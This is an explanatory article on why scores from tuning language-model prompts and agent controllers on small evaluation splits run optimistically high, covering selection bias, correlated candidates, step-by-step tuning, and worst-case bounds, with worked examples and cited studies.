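# Optimistic bias from tuning prompts and agent controllers on small evaluation splits

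## How prompts and agent controllers are tuned and scored

Developers who build software on a language model mostly improve it by trial and error. They run it on a small set of test questions, look at what went wrong, change something and run it again. If they then report the score on those same questions, it tends to be higher than the software's accuracy on new ones. The size of this optimistic bias depends largely on how many questions they used and how many versions they tried.

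### Prompts, controllers and harnesses

A prompt is the part of a language model's text input that a developer writes in advance. It contains instructions and sometimes worked examples, and the software adds the user's question to it. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows one such prompt before and after tuning. The prompt tells the model how to write the second search query in a question-answering system that searches twice. The first version is a single line naming the inputs and the output. The tuned version fills most of a page and includes a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago and advice against merely paraphrasing the question.

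An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a command line. The controller is the code or rules that determine what the agent does after each step, such as searching again, retrying, handing over or stopping. Prompts, controller, tools and memory together form the harness, which *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as everything around the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This use of the word is recent; *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, traces the phrase in its title to February 2026. A fixed model and its harness make up a pipeline, and a score always measures the whole pipeline rather than the model alone.

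Suppose a question-answering agent has a cheap model, a search tool and access to a stronger, more expensive model. A user asks whether the founder of Acme was born in France. The first search returns one passage naming Mira as the founder and another giving Mira's birthplace as Alder, but neither identifies the country Alder is in. The controller can then search for Alder, pass the question and passages to the stronger model, or have the cheap model answer from the passages. The Acme case comes from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026). One controller in that paper prompts the model after each search to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and allows at most three rounds. In *The Fellowship of the Query* (2026), the controller can search or finish at each of up to 12 steps, and a separate answer generator then writes the reply from what the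 agent has gathered.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that decides when a cheap model should consult a stronger one on coding, terminal and customer-service tasks. At set moments (before the next instruction, when progress stalls, and just before delivery), the controller either does nothing or calls the stronger model. On 50 software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the cheap model alone solved 18.0%, the strong model alone 62.0%, and the cheap model with the controller 48.0%, at about half the strong model's cost. With a similar amount of advice given at random moments, the cheap model solved only 28.0%.

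So a controller can matter a good deal, but it can also do nothing useful. When the evidence was easy to find, the more elaborate controllers that Pavlíček and colleagues tried made two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, without a consistent gain in accuracy. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) added a small decision model as controller to an agent that works by typing commands. The cost per attempt rose by 19%, and the pass rate stayed at 73.0%. Developers measure a controller's effect because it is hard to predict from the design.

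Controllers also have many settings to adjust. The simplest one in the study by Vats uses a few fixed rules, which tell the agent to recover after two failing commands in a row and to give up after four in a row once it has used 40% of its allowed steps. Vats did not adjust these numbers, but someone else could try three failures, or 60%, and see whether the score went up.

### The tuning loop

To tune a pipeline, a developer repeatedly runs it on a set of items, each a scored question or task, and reads the failures. Suppose that in several failures the agent answered after one search, although the passages lacked information needed for the answer. The developer adds a rule that forces a second search in such cases, reruns the same items, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. Each version scored during this process is a candidate.

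Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who tune prompts in roughly this way, often on informal collections of test cases. One said, "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts." *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories* (2025) describes pilot tests on a small subset of the data, repeated over several cycles, as the most common way researchers refine a prompt.

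The evaluation sets are small partly because the usual advice is to start small. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a great start and urges teams to read the transcripts. It reasons, soundly, that changes early in development often have large effects, which show up even in small samples. It adds that mature agents may need larger sets because the effects get smaller. Small sets are fine for finding faults, but problems start when the same tasks also supply the published accuracy.

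A program can run the tuning loop instead of a person. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a framework in which an optimizer takes a pipeline, a metric and a set of training examples, possibly only a handful, and returns a version of the pipeline tuned to score higher on that metric. GEPA, an optimizer built by Agrawal and colleagues, has a language model read the record of a few runs and rewrite a prompt in response. After many rounds, it returns the candidate with the best average score on a validation set. Automation saves labour but does not remove the optimistic bias, because, as Xia and colleagues point out, the candidates in each round depend on measurements from the same tasks in earlier rounds.

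### What each part of the data is for

A split is a subset of the available items used for tuning or testing. A pilot split is one whose scores or failures a person or program looked at while tuning the pipeline. A holdout is a split that influenced no decision before the developer froze the pipeline. Freezing means fixing the pipeline and the scoring rule so that no later result can change them.

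A split becomes pilot data once its scores are seen during tuning, even if nobody reads its questions, because a score alone can decide which candidate survives. In the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, the optimizers could read the training items in full but saw only scores for the validation items. Both of those splits are therefore pilot data, and only the third split, which was kept apart for the final test, is a holdout.

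Before the final evaluation, Vats froze the list of 21 held-out tasks and every configuration by recording a checksum of the list and a fingerprint of each configuration. These short codes would reveal any later change. Vats then ran 315 trials, having used eight other tasks for development. However, Vats had already run the 21 held-out tasks without a controller to sort them by difficulty, and had set the limits on steps and spending above the highest values in those runs. The same limits applied to every controller, so this probably favoured none of them, but information from held-out tasks can easily leak into a design this way.

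Optimism is the reported score minus the expected accuracy on fresh items (new items from the same source). If a developer reports 80% for a pipeline that would get 76% of fresh questions right, the optimism is 4 points. A single reported score can also be too low, but the concern with pilot splits is that their scores tend to be too high.

Around 2020, researchers reported that language models could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which they called few-shot learning. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) showed in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that many of those results had used a much larger set of held-out examples to choose the prompt. They called this practice "tuned" few-shot learning and reserved "true" few-shot learning for cases where only those few examples are available.

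One study tested how well prompts can be chosen without extra examples. It covered nine models and 41 kinds of factual relation, such as a person's birthplace, with about a dozen candidate prompts for each relation. Two standard methods were used to choose among the prompts with only five examples. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement in the models tested that way.

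The gap may be somewhat overstated. Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt and scored it on the same examples, so part of its lead could be selection bias, the optimism that arises when the same score is used both to choose the winner and to report its performance. Their main point, that examples used to choose a prompt are data the method has used, doesn't depend on the exact figure. They ask researchers to count those examples, list all the prompts they considered, and run the final test once if possible.

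### How far a score can be off

Even a clean score is only an estimate. A pipeline that would correctly answer 70% of all questions from some source will not get exactly 35 right in every set of 50. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population and asks how far the test score is likely to fall from the population average.

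For items marked right or wrong the answer is short. Let p be the accuracy over the whole population. One random item scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error, the typical distance between the score and p, is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.70 and n = 50, the variance is 0.21/50 = 0.0042, so the standard error is about 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points, which is a little over three questions. Scores of 64% and 76% would both be unremarkable for this pipeline. The usual 95% range of ±1.96 standard errors runs from about 57% to 83%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, and with 250 items it is still 2.9 points.

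The 95% range assumes that scores follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals built on this assumption are unreliable for small test sets, so 57% to 83% is a rough guide. The formula also assumes that items are independent. When several questions are about the same text, the answers tend to be right or wrong together, and the real error is larger. Miller calculated it for a reading-comprehension test of this kind and got about three times the figure that assumes independence.

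A developer who reruns the same 50 questions with the same pipeline will often also see a different score. Language models pick their words partly at random, and in an agent one early difference can lead to a different search, a different passage and a different answer. The 6.5 points already include this variation, because the formula describes a single run on randomly drawn questions and so covers randomness in both the questions and the answers. In an example by Miller where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two thirds of the variance comes from the answers. Repeated runs can average away that part of the variance, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions.

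*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The study ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, which control the randomness of a model's output, ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the spread, because the servers that run the models introduce small numerical differences. Several combinations reached a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would be nearly 5 points on 50 tasks of the same kind, since the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

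Other measurements also show a large effect. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, two runs that should have been identical gave opposite results on 113 of 980 tasks, again at temperature zero. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran different configurations repeatedly on four tasks. Among genuine attempts, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. If an agent gains two questions out of 50 after an edit, the gain may therefore come from the edit or from run-to-run variation.

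### A running example

Suppose a developer has 250 questions from one source and randomly divides them into five splits of 50. The pipeline is the question-answering agent described above, which uses a cheap model and a search tool and can consult a stronger model. The developer can change the prompts and the controller, but not the two models.

The developer starts on split 1, reads the failures, edits, reruns, and keeps whichever version scores higher. After some rounds, the developer takes the best version and repeats the process on split 2 and then split 3. The developer then freezes the prompts, the controller and the scoring rule, and runs the pipeline once on splits 4 and 5, whose questions and scores nobody has looked at until then.

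Splits 1 to 3 are therefore pilot splits, with 150 questions in total, and splits 4 and 5 form a holdout of 100. If the pipeline's accuracy on fresh questions is near 70%, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 points on either holdout split and about 4.6 points on both combined.

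## Why the best score on a small split is too high

The standard error of 6.5 points applies to one pipeline scored on 50 questions, where the score is about as likely to be too high as too low. When a developer scores ten candidates on split 1 and reports the highest score, that score is likely to be too high. The top candidate usually finishes first partly because it is better than the others and partly because these 50 questions happened to suit it, an advantage it won't have on new questions.

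*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. A company that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect, on average, to get less value than it estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. For prompts and controllers, the size of the effect is easiest to calculate when the developer writes all the candidates first and then scores each one once on the same split. Tuning step by step is harder to analyse because earlier scores shape later candidates.

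### Why the error has a direction

A candidate's observed score is its true accuracy (its expected accuracy on fresh items) plus noise that averages zero over the splits the developer might have drawn. Let W be the candidate with the highest observed score and B the one with the highest true accuracy; they may be the same.

A short proof by Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, needs only two facts. W's score is at least as high as B's, because W won. W's true accuracy is no higher than B's, because B is the best candidate. It follows that

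score of W − accuracy of W ≥ score of B − accuracy of B

The right-hand side is the noise in B's score, which averages zero because the scores had no influence on which candidate is B. The left-hand side is the optimism, so its average cannot be negative. This holds for any number of items, even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or the candidates aren't independent. Finding the size of the optimism, however, requires some assumptions.

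### Ten equally good candidates

Suppose all ten candidates have a true accuracy of 70%, and the errors in their measured scores are independent and roughly normally distributed. The winner's score is then 70% plus the largest of the ten errors. Each error, divided by the standard error, roughly follows a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If F(v) is the chance that one draw falls below a value v, the chance that all N draws fall below v is F(v) to the power N. This is smaller than F(v), so the largest draw tends to be higher than a typical one. Call its average e(N). In the figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reprints, e(N) is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. The expected excess of the winning score is therefore

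optimism = e(N) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With N = 10, n = 50 and p = 0.70, this is 1.54 × 6.5, or about 10 points. The developer would report 80% on average for a pipeline that gets 70% of fresh questions right. In this example the ten versions are equally good, so the apparent improvement is entirely luck.

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 100 raises e(N) only from 1.54 to 2.51. A common shortcut for e(N), √(2 ln N), is too high for small pools. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) notes that it gives 1.67 for four candidates, where the correct value is 1.03. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that for bell-curve noise the bias is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. With 200 questions, the 10-point bias would fall to 5 points.

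### Candidates that share their errors

Real candidates are far from independent. All ten versions of the question-answering agent use the same cheap model and search tool and answer the same 50 questions. If the search tool cannot find the passage a question needs, every version will probably get that question wrong. When split 1 happens to contain many such questions, all ten scores fall together. This shared drop favors no candidate, and it averages out over many splits.

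To put this into the formula, divide each candidate's noise into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the noise variance and the candidate's own part for 1 − r. The highest score then equals the true accuracy, plus the shared part, plus the largest of the individual parts. The shared part averages zero, and the individual parts have a standard deviation √(1 − r) times as large as before. So

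optimism = e(N) × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − r)

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) has the same factor of √(1 − r) for groups of equally correlated normal estimates. At r = 0.8 the factor is 0.45, which reduces the 10 points to about 4.5.

A developer can estimate the correlation r by counting the items on which two candidates disagree. If both have accuracy p, and d is the share of items that exactly one of them gets right, then r = 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)). At p = 0.70, r = 0.8 means the two disagree on 8.4% of items, or about four questions in 50. The table gives the expected optimism in percentage points for equally good candidates on 50 questions at 70% accuracy.

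| Candidates | e(N) | Independent | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 16.3 | 7.3 |

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) show how correlated such scores are in practice in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They ran one seven-billion-parameter model in eight configurations, which differed in temperature, in whether the prompt contained worked examples and in whether it asked for step-by-step reasoning. They scored each configuration on 4,000 questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro and treated the results as the true accuracies. Then they drew small test sets from those questions 20,000 times and recorded which configuration scored highest each time.

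With 64 questions per test set, their figures imply a typical noise of 6.0 points per score. The best of eight independent, equally good candidates would then score 8.5 points too high on average. The largest noise among the eight averaged 5.2 points, which corresponds to an r of about 0.64. For their other three language benchmarks, the same calculation gives an r between 0.54 and 0.75. Those configurations differed substantially, so an r of 0.8 is plausible for more similar candidates, such as prompts that differ by only a few sentences.

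Giving each candidate its own questions avoids the shared errors but makes the bias much worse. When Viakhirev and colleagues divided the 64 questions into eight sets of eight, the winning score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 18.9 points on average, compared with 3.1 points when all eight configurations answered all 64. Across their experiments, which also covered small image and medical classifiers, separate items produced a median of 4.9 times as much bias as shared ones. The bias grows because each candidate has fewer items and because good or bad luck with the questions no longer affects all candidates equally.

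The bell curve is an approximation, and how well it works depends on the scores. For the 64 shared MMLU-Pro questions, it predicted 3.05 points of bias, and the measured bias was 3.09. It did much worse for classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate and were scored on only eight items each, predicting 7.6 to 7.9 points when the actual bias was 2.1 to 2.4. A candidate with a true accuracy of 97% cannot score more than 3 points too high, so the formula is likely to overstate the bias for pipelines near the top of the scale.

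### When some candidates are really better

So far, all candidates have had the same true accuracy, which makes the expected optimism largest. If their true accuracies differ, a better candidate with less luck can beat the luckiest one. The winner's noise can never exceed the largest noise in the pool, so real differences can only reduce the expected optimism. De la Pena and colleagues prove that the extra gain from being able to switch to a new leader after one more item is greatest when the candidates are tied. This gain disappears once the leader is too far ahead for one item to change the order.

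Differences between the options' true values have to be fairly large before they reduce the bias much. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and independent noise. Their corrected results, issued in 2007, show the bias shrinking more slowly as the gap widens than they first reported. When the true values were equal, the winner's estimate was 0.85 standard deviations of the noise too high. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbouring options, it was still 0.54 too high (the original paper had 0.22), and with a gap of two it was 0.21 too high.

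In the running example, with r = 0.8, the noise that candidates do not share has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Three candidates with true accuracies of about 67%, 70% and 73% would still give an average optimism of about 1.6 points. Prompt edits often change accuracy by less than these 3-point gaps, so near ties are realistic.

Hu and Tang give a formula for larger pools. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and u that of the noise they do not share. If both follow bell curves, then

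optimism = e(N) × u²/√(s² + u²)

When s is zero, this equals e(N) × u, the result for equally good candidates. If the true accuracies of the ten candidates in the running example had a spread of 2.9 points, equal to their unshared noise, the optimism would fall from 4.5 to about 3.2 points. The winner would score on average 6.3 points above the mean of the ten, and half of that lead would come from higher true accuracy.

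Hu and Tang tested this on prompts that several Qwen models had rewritten. In each round, they chose the best of four rewrites on a small set of items, then measured how much of its lead over the round's average remained on other items. Across nine settings and sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula predicted the remaining share with an average error of about 6 percentage points. With 16 items, only 1 to 51% of the lead remained, depending on the setting. The predictions were less accurate where a few rewrites were far worse than the rest, because these made the pool look more varied than the rewrites that could plausibly be chosen.

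### Pools of a hundred prompts

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, a preprint from August 2026, reports measurements for much larger pools. They come from four correctness matrices, which are tables that record which answers were right, with a row for each prompt and a column for each item. A researcher can use such a table to simulate many selections by drawing prompts and items at random, without running the model again. The tasks were to classify film reviews by sentiment (SST-2), sentences as subjective or objective (Subj) and news by topic (AG News). The two models were small, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

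The number of prompts, N, ranged from 1 to 100 and the number of items, m, from 20 to 200. The bias increased with N and fell roughly as 1/√m. On Subj it reached 8.8 percentage points with 100 prompts and 100 items. The preprint also estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behave like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts.

A useful definition of the effective number of candidates is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same bias. In the running example, the ten candidates have an expected excess of 4.5 points at r = 0.8, which is 0.69 standard errors. Since e(N) is 0.56 for two candidates and 0.85 for three, the effective number is between two and three.

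Under this definition, the preprint's effective number of 3.5 candidates is inconsistent with its measured bias of 8.8 points. With 100 items, the standard error is at most 5 points, which it reaches at an accuracy of 50%. For 3.5 candidates, e(N) is about 0.95, so the bias should be at most 4.7 points. A bias of 8.8 points would require at least 16 independent candidates, and more if the accuracy is far from 50%. The error is probably in the effective number, since the measured bias is close to the 8.9 points expected from 100 equally good prompts with r = 0.5 and an accuracy near 50%.

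One of the preprint's two estimates of that number is a participation ratio, which measures how far the variation in a set of results is concentrated in a few patterns (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). For N equally correlated candidates, it equals N/(1 + (N − 1)r²). With 100 candidates, a ratio of 3.5 corresponds to r of about 0.53, and the correlation formula then gives a bias of up to 8.6 points, close to the measured value. The ratio is therefore compatible with the measured bias, but it can't be used as the number of candidates in e(N). It mostly reflects errors that the candidates share, and these cancel when candidates are compared. The winner depends on the 100 candidates' smaller individual errors, which barely affect the ratio.

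An effective number of independent candidates calculated for averages can mislead in the same way when applied to the best score. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on majority voting in mathematics competitions, uses the formula N/(1 + (N − 1)r), which makes eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. For the expected maximum, eight such candidates are equivalent to about five independent ones.

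This does not settle the matter, because the preprint's second estimate, calculated backwards from the observed selection gap, still agrees with the low figure. An estimate calculated that way should fit e(N). The unit of noise may explain the mismatch. For 3.5 independent candidates to produce a bias of 8.8 points, one unit would have to be about 9 points, far more than the sampling noise of 100 items. It could be that large if the calculation used the whole spread of the prompts' scores, including real differences between good and bad prompts. The low figure may also combine tasks and pool sizes other than the one with the largest bias. Until someone resolves this, the measured biases are a better guide than the effective numbers.

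The preprint says that correlation between candidates increases the bias beyond the textbook case of independent candidates, but in the formula correlation reduces it. The preprint's own finding that a correction based on the full number of candidates is too large also suggests that correlation reduces the bias.

It also finds that prompts written by a language model add much less diversity than others. Their effective number is 0.017 to 0.041 per prompt, against 0.14 to 0.24 for hand-written prompts and for paraphrases. Language models may well write prompts that resemble one another, but group size could explain much of the difference, because the effective number per prompt falls automatically as a group gets larger. At r = 0.8, ten prompts have a participation ratio of 1.5, or 0.15 per prompt, and eighty have 1.6, or 0.02 per prompt. A participation ratio cannot be less than 1, so a value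 of 0.017 per prompt requires a group of nearly 60, which leaves about 50 prompts for the other two groups together.

### A good choice with an inflated score

A developer can choose the right candidate even when its score is biased. If all the candidates answered the same items and there is no other reason to prefer one of them, the highest scorer is usually the best choice available. In the MMLU-Pro experiment by Viakhirev and colleagues, the winner on 64 shared questions was on average only 0.44 points less accurate than the best configuration, but its score was about 3.5 points above its true accuracy. In the corrected simulation by Smith and Winkler, a gap of one standard deviation led to the right choice 73% of the time, but the winner's estimate was still too high by 0.54 standard deviations. The bias is greatest when the candidates are equally good, even though any choice is then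 right.

The highest scorer can be a poor choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one candidate got 9 of 10 questions right and another got 170 of 200. The first scored higher, 90% to 85%, but its standard error is about 9 points, compared with 2.5 for the second. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which combine each score with what the developer expected beforehand. Noisier scores move further towards that expectation, which can change the ranking. If all scores are equally noisy and the developer expected the same of every candidate, they all move towards that expectation in the same proportion, so the winner stays the same but its estimate is lower and more realistic.

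The developer in the running example can therefore keep the winner from split 1, but should expect it to score lower on split 2. If the ten candidates all had a true accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.8, the winner would on average score 74.5% on split 1 and 70% on split 2, before any further edits. A drop of that size does not mean that split 2 is harder or the pipeline has stopped working.

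## What changes when tuning is done step by step on the same split

In the last example, all ten candidates existed before the developer scored any of them. In most tuning, the developer builds each new version from the one they kept after the last test. This is adaptive reuse, meaning earlier results on a split affect what the developer tries next on that split.

In step-by-step tuning, results on the split can influence later edits in two ways. They determine which version the next edit starts from, and they can suggest the edit itself if the developer reads the failed questions and writes a rule to fix those failures. The first effect alone can produce a large bias, which is simple enough to calculate.

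### Ten edits that do nothing

Suppose every edit is useless. Each edit changes the pipeline's answers to 4 of the 50 questions in split 1, which matches the correlation of 0.8 in the running example. Each changed answer is equally likely to fix a wrong answer or break a right one. Across all questions from the source, fixes and breaks cancel out, so the true accuracy stays at 70%.

The four changes can turn out in 16 equally likely ways. In six of them the score stays the same, in four it rises by two items, in one it rises by four, and in the other five it falls. The developer keeps every edit that raises the score and undoes the rest, so the falls cost nothing. The average gain per attempt is

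(4 × 2 + 1 × 4)/16 = 0.75 items

Each accepted edit becomes part of the next starting version, so the gains add up. After ten attempts, the developer has accepted about three edits and gained an average of 7.5 correct answers out of 50, or 15 percentage points. A pipeline that started at 70% now scores 85% on split 1 but still answers 70% of fresh questions correctly.

Now suppose the developer writes ten such edits in advance, tries each one separately on the original pipeline and keeps only the best. There is a 48% chance that at least one of them gains four items, and otherwise the best almost always gains two. The average is 2.9 items, or about 6 points. (This is a little more than the 4.5 points in the earlier table because two edits made separately from the same version can differ from each other on eight answers.)

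The first developer keeps the lucky gains from every accepted edit, while the second keeps the gain from only one. With twenty edits instead of ten, the best single edit gains 3.4 items on average and can never gain more than four. The step-by-step gain doubles to 15 items, which would take the pipeline from 35 right answers to all 50.

That is clearly unrealistic, because the calculation assumes that each accepted edit changes answers that earlier edits left alone, and that there are always plenty of wrong answers left to fix. A pipeline that scores 85% on split 1 has only seven or eight wrong answers left, and an edit that changes answers at random will mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

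A more realistic model lets each edit redraw the answers to nine or ten random questions, with a 70% chance that each new answer is right. At first this changes about four answers, as before. But the further the score has climbed above 70%, the more likely a redraw is to lower it. A rough calculation gives a gain of about 5 items, or 10 points, after ten attempts. The best of ten separate edits still gains about 6 points, so step-by-step tuning still inflates the score more, though the gap is smaller than in the previous model.

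Luck also accumulates only if an edit has lasting effects. If the ten versions were the same pipeline run ten times, each run's lucky answers would be independent of the others', and keeping the highest score would introduce no more bias than picking the best of ten. Real edits probably produce both lasting changes and run-to-run variation. Some edits do help, and the same rule keeps those too.

Ten decisions to accept or reject an edit can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different pipelines, one for each combination of edits. If the effects of the edits add up, a developer who keeps every edit that raises the score ends up with the same pipeline as if they had scored all 1,024 and picked the best, even though they ran only ten tests.

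### What worst-case bounds can guarantee

The same count appears in mathematical guarantees about how far a score can be off. For one pipeline that the developer fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on n independent items misses the true accuracy by more than ε. That chance is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With k candidates, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. This second step is called a union bound. Setting the total to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

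error ≤ √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

For k = 10, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, all ten scores are within 17 points of the true accuracies with a probability of at least 95%, however strongly the candidates' errors are correlated.

The formula requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the data, and a developer who tunes step by step has no such list. But one can be constructed if the developer learns only one bit from the split at each step, "accept" or "reject". The first candidate is fixed, the second is one of two, depending on the first bit, the third is one of four, and so on. Across all possible sequences of bits, ten steps can produce at most 1,023 different candidates, which could in principle be listed beforehand. Replacing k by 2ᵏ in the formula accounts for all of them and raises the error bound from 17 to 23 points.

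The increase gets much larger with more steps, because ln(2ᵏ) grows in proportion to k while ln k grows slowly. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points requires about 1,200 questions for ten candidates fixed in advance and about 2,100 for ten adaptive steps. It requires about 1,700 questions for a hundred fixed candidates and about 14,600 for a hundred adaptive steps.

Most developers also see more than one bit per step. The exact score on 100 questions can take 101 values, and replacing 2 with 101 raises the bound after ten steps to about 50 points. If the developer also reads the questions, the number of possible edits is too large for this kind of counting to be useful.

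Even the 23-point guarantee has little practical value, because for a pipeline that scores 70%, it only places the true accuracy between 47% and 93%. The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for the unluckiest possible search. But even without any search, for a single fixed candidate and 100 questions, it gives 14 points, while the usual 95% range at 70% accuracy is about 9 points either way. The typical error may be much smaller than these upper bounds.

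In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem for their own prompt optimizer. The optimizer keeps several prompts at a time, has language models criticize and rewrite parts of them, scores the rewrites on a fixed validation split and keeps the best. One configuration used 500 validation examples from SST-5, a five-grade sentiment task, and could score up to 1,001 candidates in 50 rounds. If those candidates had been fixed in advance, the formula would bound the error at 10.3 points, compared with 6.1 for a single prompt.

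The paper explains why 10.3 points is not a valid guarantee for the optimizer. The optimizer used validation scores to choose which prompts to keep and rewrite, so the set of candidates itself depended on those scores. Suppose someone scores a hundred equally good prompts and keeps the top five. The largest overestimate among the five is then the largest among all hundred, so a union bound over only five prompts would be too small.

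To get a valid bound, Acharya and colleagues count every prompt that the search could have reached in 50 edits, regardless of the scores. The resulting bound is more than 24 points even if each prompt has only two possible edits, and they call it correct but not informative. With a thousand possible edits per prompt, the same formula gives 59 points.

In one set of the paper's runs, the optimized prompt scored 59.9% on the validation split and 56.3% on a separate test split, while the original prompt scored 54.0% and 56.2%. The search therefore gained 5.9 points on the examples it used for selection and 0.1 points on the test examples. Measured against the test split, the optimized prompt's validation score was 3.6 points too high. The apparent gain was 5.8 points too high, because the original prompt happened to do worse on the validation split than on the test split. The paper's main comparisons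 use test accuracy where a separate test split was available, so this bias doesn't affect those results.

A PAC-Bayes bound can be tighter than the union bound, which treats all candidates as equally plausible beforehand. The developer assigns each possible prompt a probability P before seeing the data, and ln(1/P) replaces ln k. This makes the bound tighter for prompts given a higher probability. The bound also holds for a prompt found by adaptive search, as long as the probabilities were set independently of the data.

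Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, took these probabilities from a language model, which gave natural-sounding prompts higher values. They tuned prompts for detecting hate speech in online comments with 150 to 300 examples. Their tightest bound, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", limited the error rate to 46.8% with 90% confidence, while the error rate on test data was 11.2%. A guarantee of 53% accuracy on a yes-or-no task is not much better than a coin toss, and they concede that the bound may be too loose to be useful.

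Even that short question had a probability of only about 1 in 36 million, so it loosened the bound as much as a choice among 36 million equally plausible prompts would. A page-long prompt would have a far smaller probability, and its bound would almost certainly exceed 100% on a dataset of this size.

Favouring plain prompts may also reduce overfitting. When Madras and colleagues tuned for accuracy alone, they got a long, detailed question with an error rate of 8.7% on the tuning examples and 14.1% on test data. Minimizing the bound instead gave them "Is this hate speech?", with error rates of 13.1% and 11.2%. However, the confidence intervals for the test results overlap, and the experiment used a single dataset.

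### A gate that is used more than once

A common safeguard is to develop edits on one split and accept them only if they also do well on a second split, the gate. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a program that improves a pipeline this way and reports enough detail to assess the gate. The task was LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. Each run used 50 questions for tuning and 100 others for the gate.

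In each round, the program sorts the failures on the tuning questions by cause and prompts a language model to write a repair. The repair can change the prompt or the way the pipeline ranks and orders retrieved text. It must pass automatic code checks, then reduce the targeted type of failure on the tuning questions without lowering overall accuracy there. If it meets these conditions, the program tests it on the gate and accepts it unless the score drops.

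In an early run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the tuning questions, from 70% to 88%, but by only 4 points on the gate. A true gain of 4 points would account for two of the nine extra tuning questions that the pipeline got right. The prompt from this run contained wording tied to particular questions, such as a literal "how many weddings" example, and Nakajima found that clauses of this kind did not generalize. The exact size of the difference is uncertain because the run's per-question results are lost and the 4-point gain is about as large as the estimated variation between repeated runs.

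Nakajima then ran the program on five new random divisions of the 500 questions. For each run, the table shows what happened to the candidates and compares the final pipeline's accuracy on the gate with the original pipeline's.

| Random seed | Written | Failed code check | Failed on tuning questions | Failed on gate | Accepted | Final change on gate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | +8 |
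| 11 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | +6 |
| 23 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | +5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | +10 |
| 101 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 6 | +1 |
| Total | 44 | 1 | 27 | 2 | 14 | |

The tuning questions eliminated 27 candidates, while the gate eliminated only 2 of the 16 that reached it. The paper's abstract nevertheless credits the gate with rejecting many overfitted candidates. Nakajima takes the gate's low rejection count as a sign that there was little selection on it, but a lenient gate would also reject few candidates. A useless edit that changes four answers would usually pass, because it has an 11 in 16 chance of leaving the score the same or higher.

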